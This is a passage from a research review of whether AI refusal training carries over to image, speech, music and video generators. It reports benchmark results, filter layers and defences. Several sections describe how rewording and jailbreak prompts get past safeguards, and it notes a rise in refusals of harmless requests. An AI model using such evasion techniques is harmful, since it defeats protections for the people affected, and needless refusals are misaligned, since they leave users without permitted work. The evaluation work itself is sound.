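| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 43.1% | −0.5 |

All of the 12 models except Nexus-GEN had a higher unsafe rate for images than for text. But the image and text tests used different requests. The image tasks share 781 target scenes, and the text tasks share 1,226 target pieces of writing. Only the text targets include cybersecurity, privacy and financial scams, and only the image targets include infringements of legal rights. Part of each gap could therefore come from one set of requests being harder to refuse, or from the judges being stricter about images.

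The choice of judge also matters. For GPT-5, the gap is large with either judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 27.3% of its images and 2.1% of its text as unsafe, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 28.5% and 12.3%. For Gemini 2.5, which output is riskier depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 45.4% of its images and 22.6% of its text, but GPT-5 Nano flagged slightly more of its text (52.3%) than its images (48.9%). The Nexus-GEN exception also depends on the judge, since GPT-5 Nano flagged 63.5% of its images and 56.6% of its text.

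Lee and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures and Gemini 2.5 Pro for text, so the gap in the Gemini figures could simply be a difference between two models. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's architecture. Aerni and colleagues think it probably represents text and images in a shared form, but acknowledge that a separate component may generate the images.

Several of the open models are also "unified" only in a loose sense. BLIP3-o, for example, attaches a diffusion model to a frozen Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its text rate of 47.7% is close to the 48.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone, as expected, since the same network writes the text. The diffusion model draws its pictures, so BLIP3-o belongs with the text-encoder systems. Janus-Pro is a better test of a single network, and its gap of 13.8 points is about the same.

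A low text rate doesn't always mean that a model refuses well. Show-o has by far the largest gap between its text and image rates, and its language network is Phi-1.5, an early and small model. Its successor, Show-o2, uses Qwen2.5. The text rate rose from 15.5% in Show-o to 54.1% in Show-o2, while the image rate rose by only 5 points. Show-o's text rate was probably low because the model often failed to write the requested text. Lee and colleagues suspect that the change of language network caused the difference, and they report that none of the open models showed any sign of working safety filters.

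Comparisons among the four image tasks are fairer because the tasks share the same target scenes. GPT-5's unsafe rate was 26.4% when the whole request was in text, 29.0% for editing a picture, 31.3% for editing over several turns and 34.8% for combining two pictures. In the last three tasks, each part of the request looks fairly harmless, and the harm appears only when the parts are combined. A model that learned to refuse from openly harmful sentences therefore has fewer cues to refuse these requests.

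Some open models showed the opposite pattern. OmniGen2's rate of unsafe output fell from 55.8% for text requests to 26.1% for requests to combine pictures. Lee and colleagues suspect that open models often fail to follow the more complicated requests and produce something unrelated, which tends to be safe. If so, their rates of unsafe output will rise as they get better at following instructions.

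### Written refusals and system blocks

UniSAFE also distinguishes two kinds of refusal by commercial products. In a model-level refusal, the model writes that it won't help. In a system-level refusal, the product returns an error message or nothing. Lee and colleagues identified model-level refusals by searching the start of each reply for phrases such as "I cannot".

GPT-5 refused more often than Gemini 2.5 on every task. On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model itself, while most of Gemini's came from the surrounding system. On image tasks, all refusals by both products came from the surrounding system. Most of GPT-5's safe outcomes were refusals rather than harmless pictures or answers, so this blocking seems to account for much of its advantage over Gemini in images.

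This pattern suggests that the refusals GPT-5 learned in text have little direct effect on its image generation. It isn't proof, because an error message with no image could mean either that a filter blocked the image or that the chat model refused to start it.

A model might also recognise that a picture is harmful without refusing to draw it. To test for this, Lee and colleagues asked each model whether its own outputs were unsafe and compared the answers with the outside judges' verdicts. With $R(y_j)$ for the judge's verdict on output $y_j$ and $S(y_j)$ for the model's own, the self-awareness score is

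$$\text{SAS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[R(y_j)=S(y_j)\big],$$

the share of outputs on which the two agree.

Most models had self-awareness scores of around 60%, but a model whose outputs are 60% unsafe can get that score by calling everything unsafe. GPT-5 had the safest outputs but a low self-awareness score, which again suggests that its safety depends on something other than its own assessment of what it produced. It would be more useful to report separately how many unsafe outputs a model recognised and how many safe ones it wrongly called unsafe.

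### Requests for text and a picture together

Unified models can also answer with text and a picture that support each other, such as false news with a fabricated photograph. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 495 harmful requests for such answers in *UnifiedAttack*. They selected 403 from an existing benchmark because a picture would make the result more harmful, and wrote 92 new ones about disinformation. GPT-4o-mini scored the severity of each combined answer from 0 to 10, and a score of 4 or more counted as unsafe.

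The table gives the unsafe rates for plain requests, with no attempt to get around the safeguards.

| Model | All requests | Hate speech | Illegal activity | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 24.2% | 11.0% | 10.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 8.3% | 1.6% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 32.5% | 5.5% | 35.9% | 60.9% |
| BAGEL | 44.0% | 11.0% | 39.1% | 59.8% |

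Even the safest of these models complied with about a quarter of the plain requests. Prompts designed to get past the safeguards raised the overall compliance rates to between 66% and 98%. All five models are fairly old, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

The topic mattered more than the model. GPT-4.1 almost never gave an unsafe answer about illegal activity but did so for 40.2% of the disinformation requests. Developers may have trained refusals more thoroughly for crime than for forged evidence, which can look like an ordinary design job. The scoring also explains some of the differences. UniSAFE describes BAGEL as an open model without working filters, yet BAGEL had a low rate for hate speech. The severity score is higher for practical instructions, which hateful content seldom contains.

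UnifiedAttack can't show whether refusals protect text better than pictures, because Luo and colleagues report no separate rate for text. The judge scored the words and the picture together, so an answer with harmful text and a harmless picture could still count as unsafe. Luo and colleagues also treat each system as a language model that writes a description for a separate visual decoder. In such a system, a written refusal could stop the picture, as it could with a prompt rewriter, but the results show that the models often didn't stop it this way.

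### The layers around commercial image models

OpenAI (2025) measured how much a chat model's own refusals add to a product that already has other safeguards. In tests of GPT-4o's image generation, adding these refusals raised the share of safe outcomes from 95.5% to 97.1%, removing more than a third of the remaining unsafe outcomes. But the share of harmless requests that were correctly allowed fell from 94.1% to 85.6%, so wrongful refusals more than doubled.

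The chat model's refusals were therefore useful but had drawbacks, and the other layers provided most of the protection. Newer products keep this arrangement. ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, still relies on a policy check before generation and a monitor that can block both inputs and finished pictures. The system card describes the image generator as a tool that receives requests from elsewhere in the product, so the written decision about a request and the drawing of the image are separate steps, regardless of what the two models may share internally.

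The safeguards work better for some kinds of content than others. The table gives five more categories from OpenAI's adversarial test of GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst.

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

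Wrongdoing has the highest failure rate of any category in the card, even though most of its prompts led to safe pictures. If every blocked request would otherwise have produced an unsafe picture, the filters caught about 78% of the unsafe pictures in this category, compared with more than 99% for sexual content. The true shares are probably lower, because the filters must have blocked some requests that would have produced safe pictures. Filters can recognise nudity from the picture alone, but a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look like an ordinary diagram.

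A diagram could also contain written instructions that the chat model would refuse to type. OpenAI tested for dangerous knowledge by having its image models write their reasoning and answers inside pictures, then grading the answers. Neither of the two Images 2.5 models reached the company's "High" threshold for biological or cyber risk. OpenAI still applies the biological safeguards meant for models above the threshold, and the monitor checks every input and output picture against an image version of its biology policy. Reasoning models and human reviewers also look for patterns of biological misuse across conversations, and the company sometimes suspends accounts.

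Layers of filters can still respond to how a message is worded rather than to what it means. In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) found that rewording blocked messages without changing their meaning raised the share of requests that got a picture from gpt-image-2, an earlier OpenAI image model, from 16.3% to 43.3%. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the system had already blocked all 300 test requests once in their original wording. It was much smaller for randomly chosen messages. An outsider can't tell whether the model or one of the filters let the reworded messages through.

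### Training the pictures as well as the replies

A developer could narrow the gap by applying safety training to image tokens as well as text. For Janus-Pro, this would mean pairing a harmful request with a safe picture and training the model to produce that picture's 576 tokens. The model could then respond safely without writing text first.

Results from diffusion models suggest this could work, since AlignGuard and *FlowErase-RL* both reduced unsafe output by training generators on the pictures themselves. Neither method was tested on a model that also writes, where the training could affect the text too. For instance, a model that learned to draw boxers without blood on their faces might also start leaving blood out of written descriptions of boxing matches.

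Commercial products show modest signs of progress. Between Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, the share of hate-related test prompts that led to a safe picture rose from 82.7% to 87.7%, while the share blocked by safeguards fell from 16.9% to 11.9%. The share that led to an unsafe picture stayed at 0.36%, so users got more pictures with no measured loss of safety. The generator may have become better at answering harmful requests with safe pictures, but OpenAI also retrained its monitor and revised its policies, and the card doesn't separate the effects of these changes.

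The test that Aerni and colleagues ran on Janus-Pro would help to distinguish a model that has learned only to refuse from one with effective training on images. A developer could switch off the filters, skip the written reply and make the model draw. The first model would still produce the forbidden picture, while the second would draw something else.

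## Do text refusals carry over to speech and other audio?

Text refusals should carry over to speech more easily than to images, because the harmful part of a recording is usually its words. A model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" can say the same sentence aloud. In practice, how often speech systems refuse ranges from never to nearly always, depending on whether they include a language model, how its developer trained it and which language the text is in. Refusals learned from text also do little to prevent harm that comes from whose voice is used or how it sounds.

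### Two kinds of speech generator

A conventional text-to-speech system, such as Google's TTS service or the open-source IndexTTS, is a fairly small network built only to turn text into a recording. Its task is to pronounce the text, which doesn't involve choosing whether to answer, so it has no mechanism for refusing.

A large audio-language model is a chat model that handles sound as well as text. A user can tell it to read a passage aloud, as a text-to-speech system would, but it can also refuse. Many of these models produce a written version of the reply along with the audio. Some have a "thinker" that writes the text and a "talker" that voices it.

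A developer can also attach a conventional text-to-speech system to an ordinary text model. Refusals then carry over completely, because the system reads the model's refusal aloud.

Reading aloud is an unusual test of refusal training, though. In most harmful chat requests, the user asks the model to compose something, whereas here the user supplies the harmful sentence and the model only has to repeat it. Sometimes it should, such as when a blind person wants to hear an abusive message they received or when an audiobook includes a villain's threats.

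### How often speech systems refuse to read hateful text

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested two conventional systems and three audio-language models with a plain instruction to read harmful text aloud, in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats*. The texts were 413 English comments from YouTube and Reddit (the Ethos dataset), 881 Chinese social media posts (Mul-ZH), and 62 English sentences of their own, each with one harmful word.

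They gave each system every sentence ten times and calculated two refusal rates. Let $r_{ij}$ be 1 if the system refused sentence $i$ on attempt $j$, and 0 otherwise. For $X$ sentences,

$$R_1=\frac{1}{10X}\sum_{i=1}^{X}\sum_{j=1}^{10} r_{ij},\qquad R_2=\frac{1}{X}\sum_{i=1}^{X}\prod_{j=1}^{10} r_{ij}.$$

$R_1$ is the share of all attempts that the system refused, and $R_2$ is the share of sentences that it refused all ten times. If a system refused one sentence all ten times and another five times, $R_1$ would be 75% and $R_2$ would be 50%. $R_2$ better measures protection against a persistent user, who needs only one success.

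Each cell in the table gives $R_1$ and then $R_2$.

| System | Kind | Ethos (English) | Researchers' own set (English) | Mul-ZH (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TTS | Conventional | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| IndexTTS | Conventional | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio | Audio-language | 87.0% / 80.1% | 71.1% / 61.3% | 36.1% / 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | Audio-language, specialised for reading aloud | 42.8% / 13.6% | 10.0% / 8.1% | 0% / 0% |
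| Qwen-omni-turbo | Audio-language | 9.9% / 9.2% | 0% / 0% | 2.4% / 0.1% |

The conventional systems read all of the text aloud. GPT-4o-mini-audio refused most of the English text. Its refusals seem to depend on meaning as well as on particular words, since it still refused more than 60% of the time on Ethos sentences in which a separate tool found no toxic word.

Its refusals were much less reliable in Chinese. It refused about a third of the attempts, but it refused only 6.3% of the sentences on all ten tries. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers have more English material for safety training.

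GPT-4o-mini-tts is built on GPT-4o-mini-audio, yet it refused about half as often on Ethos and never refused in Chinese. Chen and colleagues suggest that the extra training for reading aloud weakened its safeguards. OpenAI may also have relaxed them on purpose, since customers expect a reading tool to read what they give it. The study did not measure over-refusal, so it can't show which system better balances refusing harmful text with reading harmless text.

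Qwen-omni-turbo's recordings were less toxic than its refusal rate alone would explain. The researchers transcribed the recordings and rated the transcripts' toxicity from 0 to 1. On Ethos, the conventional systems averaged 0.8. Qwen-omni-turbo would have averaged about 0.72 if it had read everything it didn't refuse word for word, but it averaged 0.54. On the Chinese posts, the same calculation gives 0.78, but the measured average was 0.37. The model may have dropped or softened some words. It may also have refused in ways the researchers missed, because they identified refusals by their opening phrases.

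Qwen-omni-turbo's low refusal rates suggest that the main difficulty is getting a model to treat reading a sentence aloud as something to refuse, rather than getting a written refusal into speech. The study doesn't settle this, because nobody asked the same models to type out the same sentences.

### Checking the words before release

Chen and colleagues attacked five commercial systems, including a text model with a separate voice attached, and refusals fell sharply. They then tested a simple defence on GPT-4o-mini-audio, using their own set of 62 sentences. Before releasing the audio, the provider runs a moderation tool on the text the model produces with it. This caught between 57% and 93% of the harmful recordings, depending on the attack. The 93% assumes the provider can recover the sentence an attacker has disguised, and without that step the highest figure was about 85%.

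A spoken reply is easier to check than an image because its words are already available as text, which the user has had no chance to tamper with. A filter on an image generator has to interpret the picture.

A platform that hosts recordings can run a similar check on their transcripts. In the same tests, this caught at least 66% of harmful clips, but the rate dropped considerably when the researchers altered the recordings first. For most of the attacks, transcripts of unaltered recordings got higher harm scores than the text the model emitted. The emitted text and the spoken words may not always match, in which case a provider would do better to check both.

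### The same request typed and spoken

The cleanest test of whether refusals carry over to speech would be to give one model the same typed request twice and have it answer once in text and once in speech. No published study seems to have done this. Researchers have mostly varied the input instead, comparing typed requests with spoken ones.

Some open models refused harmful requests less reliably in speech than in text. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) measured how often models failed to refuse harmful queries, first as text and then as synthetic speech in six emotional styles. Qwen2-Audio failed to refuse 0.96% of the typed queries and an average of 4.98% of the spoken ones. For Typhoon-audio, the rates were 56.35% and 79.59%. Both models refused least often when the voice was neutral. The gap between the best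 and worst emotions was 4 points for Qwen2-Audio and 6 for Typhoon-audio, so for Typhoon-audio, switching from text to speech had a far larger effect than changing the speaker's emotion.

Other models do not show this weakness. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested models on risks presented as both text and audio, and found that switching to audio did not substantially reduce safety. Google's Gemini models refused more often with audio than with text, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 92.1% of harmful requests in clean recordings. Chen and colleagues also found higher refusal rates when the sentence to be repeated was a recording instead of text. GPT-4o-mini-audio's refusal rate on Ethos rose from 87.0% to 97.9%, and Qwen-omni-turbo's from 9.9% to 47.7%.

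Higher refusal rates with audio don't necessarily mean better judgement. In long conversations designed to wear down safeguards, *VoxSafeBench* found that models often gave short refusals to audio input but longer, more detailed unsafe answers to text. A model that understands speech less well may give less help of any kind, much as some image generators look safe because they misread the prompt. If so, audio's apparent safety advantage could shrink as speech recognition improves.

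Models in the same test can also differ in whether audio or text prompts lead to more toxic replies. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) compared replies to identical prompts in audio and text. Microsoft's Phi4 tended to give more toxic replies to audio and Qwen2 to text, though the differences were small.

Some researchers test spoken output, but they usually score only its words. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Software converts a written prompt to speech, the model replies in audio, and a speech recogniser transcribes the reply for scoring. This can show whether a model says something it would not write. But it switches both the input and the output from text to speech at once, and the transcript discards the sound of the voice.

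### What OpenAI reports about its voice models

GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI launched in July 2026, can listen and speak at the same time and can pass harder work to the company's other models. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained it to respond safely with the same infrastructure it uses for its flagship models. Delegated work reflects the safety training of the model that does it. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed architectural details, so outsiders can't tell how closely the voice depends on a written reply.

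OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 with its previous voice system, Advanced Voice Mode (AVM), on two sets of difficult prompts. One set came from real users' recordings, and the other from text that OpenAI generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is safer.

| Category | Users' prompts, AVM | Users' prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic prompts, AVM | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 |
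|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Hate | – | – | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | – | – | 0.61 | 0.97 |

The new model is probably safer, but the table exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing voice models handled badly, so almost any other model would have had an advantage. The one apparent decline, on emotional reliance, was not statistically significant. OpenAI did not run a text model on the same prompts, so the scores don't show how much safety is lost in speech compared with text. OpenAI has since published a card for a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, according to its *Deployment safety* page.

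GPT-Live-1 scores highest on topics such as hate and gore, where declining is often enough. It scores lowest on mental health and emotional reliance, where a good reply has to do more than decline. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) lists what a protective reply to a distressed person may need to include: acknowledging their feelings, naming the risk, saying who is at fault and giving a clear instruction. A written reply can include all of this, and the reader can skim it, but a spoken turn has to be shorter, so the model may leave something out. Safety training could therefore carry over to speech as refusals but lose some of the useful advice.

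Live speech is also harder to filter than a picture. A company can hold back an image until every check has finished, but a listener hears the start of a sentence before the model has produced the end. OpenAI's system checks inputs and outputs during the conversation, though the user may already have heard part of a harmful reply by the time it detects a problem. It can then steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text or end the call.

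### Harm in the voice

The same transcript, "I know where you live", could come from a friend offering to drop off a parcel or a stranger whispering a threat. In a cloned voice, the words could seem to come from the listener's former husband.

A recording can be thought of as a function of its words $w$, the speaker's voice $v$ and the delivery $d$, which includes tone and pace. A safeguard that examines only the words makes a decision $D(w)$. For two recordings with the same words,

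$$D(w)\ \text{is the same for}\ (w,v_1,d_1)\ \text{and}\ (w,v_2,d_2).$$

The safeguard must therefore block both the friend and the threat or allow both. Better text training can't fix this, because the safeguard never receives the information that separates the two cases.

Text refusals can still help when the user describes the voice in writing. If someone types "say this so that she's frightened", an audio-language model can recognise the purpose and decline. This protection is lost when the user supplies a sample recording or picks a voice from a menu, and types only the harmless sentence to be spoken.

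Developers therefore need safeguards that deal with the voice itself. OpenAI's testers tried impersonation, speaker identification and child-like voices on GPT-Live with its system-level protections switched off. They found that the model already complied with policy on voice cloning and impersonation, but OpenAI published no rates for either. In September 2026, OpenAI announced custom voices for developers in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. The risk of impersonation with a custom voice depends largely on who may create one and whose consent they need, which refusal training can't determine.

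OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that supported audio has included a SynthID watermark since the end of July. The watermark helps people trace a recording to OpenAI, but it doesn't stop anyone from making the recording, and it doesn't help trace audio from generators that add no watermark.

Synthetic speech is hard to detect without a watermark. Chen and colleagues tested AASIST2, a leading detector, on harmful clips from their attacks. It recognised no more than 25% of GPT-4o-mini-audio's clips as synthetic, and no more than 70% of those made by the text model with a conventional synthetic voice. When they set the detector's threshold so that it misclassified synthetic and real speech at the same rate, that rate was above 75% for GPT-4o-mini-audio, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The detector evidently scored many of these clips as more natural than real human recordings.

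Models that listen to speech have a similar problem. They should answer some questions differently when a child asks them, even though the words may be the same as an adult's. *Not the Same Protector* cites work by Kang and colleagues (2026) showing that harm can arise from a combination of the speaker's characteristics, background sounds and words. *VoxSafeBench* includes tests in which the right response depends on who is speaking, how and where. It also found that audio led to far more leaks than text in its harder privacy tests, even with the strongest model.

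Scoring this kind of harm requires a judge that takes audio as input. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) has audio-language models rate the safety of spoken dialogues from the recording, the transcript or both. Comparing the three sets of ratings could show how much rating the transcript alone misses. Chen and colleagues' toxicity scores come only from transcripts, so a flat and a menacing reading of the same words would get the same score.

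### Music and sound effects

There is very little evidence on music and sound effects. The most relevant study is *No Encore* (2025), which tests unlearning in MusicGen, an open model that generates music from text. The goal is to let artists withdraw their work from a trained model, and the study doesn't test harmful content.

One of its two methods, random labelling, retrains the generator with the prompts to be forgotten attached to the wrong music, to break the link between a prompt and the sound it used to produce. This resembles the image methods that disrupt the route from a word to a picture, and it may have the same weakness, since the model might still be able to make the music from a different prompt.

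The study measures side effects with Fréchet Audio Distance and the CLAP score, the audio counterparts of FID and the CLIP score. Neither metric shows whether a song is hateful or whether a sound effect would frighten someone.

MusicGen's text encoder is T5, which has no refusal behavior to carry over. Within music, text safeguards should work best on lyrics, because singing supplied words raises the same safety question as reading them aloud, and a provider can check the words first. Requests for a gunshot or a scream are harder to judge, because film editors need both and the harm depends mostly on where someone plays the recording. It is unclear how often current music and sound generators decline such requests, or whether replacing T5 with a chat-trained encoder would change anything.

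## Is video protected by the safety of its text components?

The text components of a video generator offer some protection against harm that the prompt states explicitly. They can miss harm that develops as the scene moves, or that comes from a picture the user supplies. Video generators also often fulfill plainly worded unsafe requests. In tests published in May 2026, six commercial video generators produced unsafe videos for 51% to 91% of unsafe prompts.

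Video prompts also tend to be long, and a prompt rewriter often expands them. The rewriter can soften a request, but it can also write out an escalation that the user only implied.

### Harm that develops over time

*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is the benchmark that many later video studies use. Of its 4,400 unsafe prompts, users of video generators wrote 2,325, GPT-4 wrote 1,230, and methods for getting past safeguards produced 845. The prompts cover pornography, borderline pornography, violence, gore, disturbing content, public figures, discrimination, political sensitivity, illegal activities, misinformation, copyright and "temporal risk".

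A video poses a temporal risk when its frames look harmless individually but are harmful in sequence. Innocent-looking movements may together form an unsafe act, an object may turn into something offensive, or a billboard may show half of a swear word and then the other half. Later studies count these as three separate categories, for a total of 14.

*TrajShield* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a different problem, in which a harmless prompt leads to harmful frames. Its example is two men having a heated argument in a car park. A generator has to invent what happens next, and a fight is a plausible continuation.

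The two problems need different checks. If $v_1,\dots,v_T$ are the frames, a filter that judges frames one at a time calculates

$$R_{\text{frame}}=\max_{t}\,S_{\text{frame}}(v_t),$$

while a filter that judges stretches of video calculates

$$R_{\text{sequence}}=\max_{t_1\le t_2}\,S_{\text{sequence}}(v_{t_1},\dots,v_{t_2}).$$

Each $S$ is 1 for unsafe material and 0 otherwise. The first filter would catch a punch in the car park but miss the swear word on the billboard. A filter that checks only the prompt might catch the swear word but would probably miss the punch.

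In 2024, most video generators were too limited for temporal risk to matter much. Pika produced unsafe videos for 81.3% of the temporal-risk prompts, while the other three models that Miao and colleagues tested did so for 2.7% to 10.1%. The researchers attributed the low rates to poor generation and expected them to rise as models improved.

### Rates for newer video generators

The rates seem to have risen. Zou and colleagues gave six commercial generators 50 plainly worded prompts from each of the 14 categories. The last column averages the three temporal categories.

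| Generator | All categories | Pornography | Gore | Public figures | Temporal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4% | 88% | 92% | 16% | 30.0% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9% | 68% | 98% | 22% | 66.7% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9% | 88% | 100% | 24% | 66.7% |
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0% | 80% | 82% | 48% | 71.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3% | 44% | 92% | 84% | 68.7% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7% | 96% | 100% | 92% | 96.0% |

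A multimodal language model judged the videos. Three people also judged the videos from Pixverse, Veo and Sora, and their overall rates were within one percentage point of the model's.

Kling has the lowest overall rate, but it produced pornography and gore about as often as most of the others, so refusing harmful requests in general doesn't explain the difference. It may be worse at complicated sequences, which most models handled poorly in 2024.

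The rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. They were only 20% to 48% on 50 prompts from SafeWatch, a collection of real-world unsafe material. The temporal prompts were also unsafe by design, so the last column doesn't show how often an innocent argument turns into a fight.

Evidence on open models is older. In *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025) measured an average unsafe rate of 48.9% for a 2025 version of Open-Sora across five T2VSafetyBench categories. For ZeroScopeT2V, a 2023 model, the rate was 68.1% on a different benchmark, SafeSora. The prompts and judging procedure differed from those used to test commercial generators, so these figures can't show whether commercial generators are safer than open ones.

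### Predicting where a scene will lead

TrajShield is a prompt rewriter that tries to anticipate escalation. A language model separates the prompt into the setting, the action and the user's general aim, then predicts the action's beginning, middle and end. At each stage $k$, it estimates three risks between 0 and 1: that the scene is already harmful ($r^{c}$), that the latest change is an escalation ($r^{t}$), and that the scene will become harmful if it continues ($r^{p}$). The highest one counts:

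$$r_k=\max\big(r_k^{c},\,r_k^{t},\,r_k^{p}\big).$$

The software finds the first stage at which $r_k$ passes a threshold and rewrites the action from that stage on. The two men would still argue in the same car park, but the scene would end in a tense standoff. If no stage passes the threshold, the software leaves the prompt unchanged.

On Sora 2, TrajShield reduced the unsafe rate from 90.7% to 20.9%. An ordinary language-model rewriter reduced it to 51.6%, a toxicity classifier to 68.3% and a banned-word list to 82.4%. Text safeguards can therefore help a good deal, especially when they account for what the generator will do with the text.

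When Zou and colleagues removed the final rewriting stage in a control experiment, Kling's unsafe rate for sequential actions was 64%, which is odd because it was 28% with no protection. The remaining stages may have made the dangerous action more explicit. If so, a rewriter that expands a prompt without making it safe could do harm.

TrajShield barely changed how well videos matched 300 harmless prompts, but those prompts described everyday activities. A film-maker who asked for a fight would get a standoff instead, and the study doesn't measure how often the system alters legitimate scenes of conflict.

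### A safe prompt with an unsafe picture

Many video services let users upload a picture as the first frame and describe what should happen next. A photograph of two rival politicians and the instruction "these two people hug" are each harmless, but together they could produce a misleading video.

*SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 392 pairs, each made up of a picture and a text prompt, that could lead to harmful videos. Many of the pairs combine a harmless picture with a harmless prompt. Filters that checked only the text or only the picture failed about 80% of the time across seven of the ten categories. The text filter caught 35% of the self-harm prompts, which often stated the harm openly, but none of the misinformation prompts. The generators tested are old, so their rates of unsafe output are weak evidence about current products, but the limits of checking one input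 at a time don't depend on the generator.

In *ConceptGuard*, Ma, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on both the picture and the text prompt. Their dataset, ConceptRisk, covers 200 unsafe concepts, 50 each for sexual content, violence, hate and illegal activity. It has 40 examples per concept, 8,000 in all, with safe versions of each picture and prompt. The researchers paired pictures and prompts so that both were unsafe, only the prompt was unsafe, or only the picture was unsafe.

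The detector uses CLIP to turn the picture and the prompt into vectors, and attention layers let each vector draw on the other. A small network then assigns weights $\omega$ to the resulting vectors $\mathbf{h}$, and a final layer $W$ combines them:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{fused}}=W\,[\,\omega_{\text{img}}\mathbf{h}_{\text{img}};\ \omega_{\text{txt}}\mathbf{h}_{\text{txt}}\,].$$

The weights let the detector rely more on the picture when the text is uninformative. The detector compares the result with each of the 200 concepts and flags the request if the best match is close enough.

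| Detector | Both unsafe | Only text unsafe | Only picture unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text only | 64.6% | 64.6% | 50.0% |
| CLIP, picture only | 77.9% | 50.0% | 77.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 95.5% | 95.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94.8% | 94.9% | 83.7% |
| ConceptGuard | 99.4% | 99.1% | 94.4% |

The 50% scores are no better than guessing. A detector that reads only the prompt must make the same decision whether the picture is safe or unsafe, so better safety training on text can't raise its score in the last column. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-OneVision, which receive both the prompt and the picture, did noticeably worse when only the picture was unsafe.

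ConceptGuard also scored 96.0% on 2,085 new cases adapted from T2VSafetyBench, without retraining. However, every harmful combination it was tested on included at least one unsafe input, so the results don't show whether it would detect harm when the picture and the prompt are each harmless on their own, as with the two politicians.

When ConceptGuard flags a request, it changes both inputs. It takes the 15 closest unsafe concepts, puts their embeddings in the columns of a table $E$, and removes everything those concepts span from the embedding $\mathbf{t}$ of each risky word:

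$$\mathbf{t}_{\text{safe}}=\big(I-E(E^\top E)^{-1}E^\top\big)\,\mathbf{t}.$$

The generator uses the altered embeddings for the first 13 denoising steps. The image editor FLUX.1 Kontext removes the closest unsafe concept from the starting picture.

Ma, Cai and colleagues tested this on 100 unsafe requests with CogVideoX, an open video generator.

| Intervention | Harmful videos |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
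| SAFREE, which changes only the text embeddings | 80% |
| Picture editing only | 62% |
| Text and picture changes for unrelated or randomly chosen concepts | 60–68% |
| ConceptGuard | 10% |

Changing both inputs clearly worked better than changing either alone, though SAFREE's poor result isn't entirely due to ignoring the picture, since it also uses a fixed list of concepts. Poorly targeted changes still removed about a quarter to a third of the harmful videos, perhaps partly by disrupting the request in general. Some of ConceptGuard's gain could also come from such disruption, because the study reports no quality scores for the protected videos.

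### A refusal vector that doesn't refuse

Facchiano and colleagues edit the video generator itself to suppress a concept. They call the edit a "refusal vector", after the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models, but the edited generator still produces a video instead of declining the prompt. Given a prompt for a nude man in front of a mirror, it shows him clothed.

The method needs five pairs of unsafe and safe inputs for each concept, such as "a red can of Coca-Cola" and "a generic red can". It runs each pair through the generator and records the generator's internal activations. The average difference between the unsafe and safe activations is the refusal vector, $\mathbf{r}$.

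This vector may include harmless content that happens to differ between the pairs. The researchers therefore project it onto a smaller set of directions, chosen to vary a lot between the unsafe and safe inputs and little among neutral prompts about things such as dogs and trees. This is the "low-rank" part of the method. If $P$ is the projection, the new weights are

$$\widetilde W=W\left(I-\lambda\,\frac{(P\mathbf{r})(P\mathbf{r})^\top}{\|P\mathbf{r}\|^2}\right),$$

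where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and $P\mathbf{r}$ points along the second axis. With $\lambda=1$, the next layer works as if the activation were (0.6, 0). An activation with nothing along that axis doesn't change.

The edit changes the feed-forward layers that follow cross-attention, the step where text enters the generator. In Open-Sora, it also changes the layers that process a conditioning image. It does not change the text encoder, so replacing the encoder with an original copy would not undo the edit.

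| Open-Sora category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
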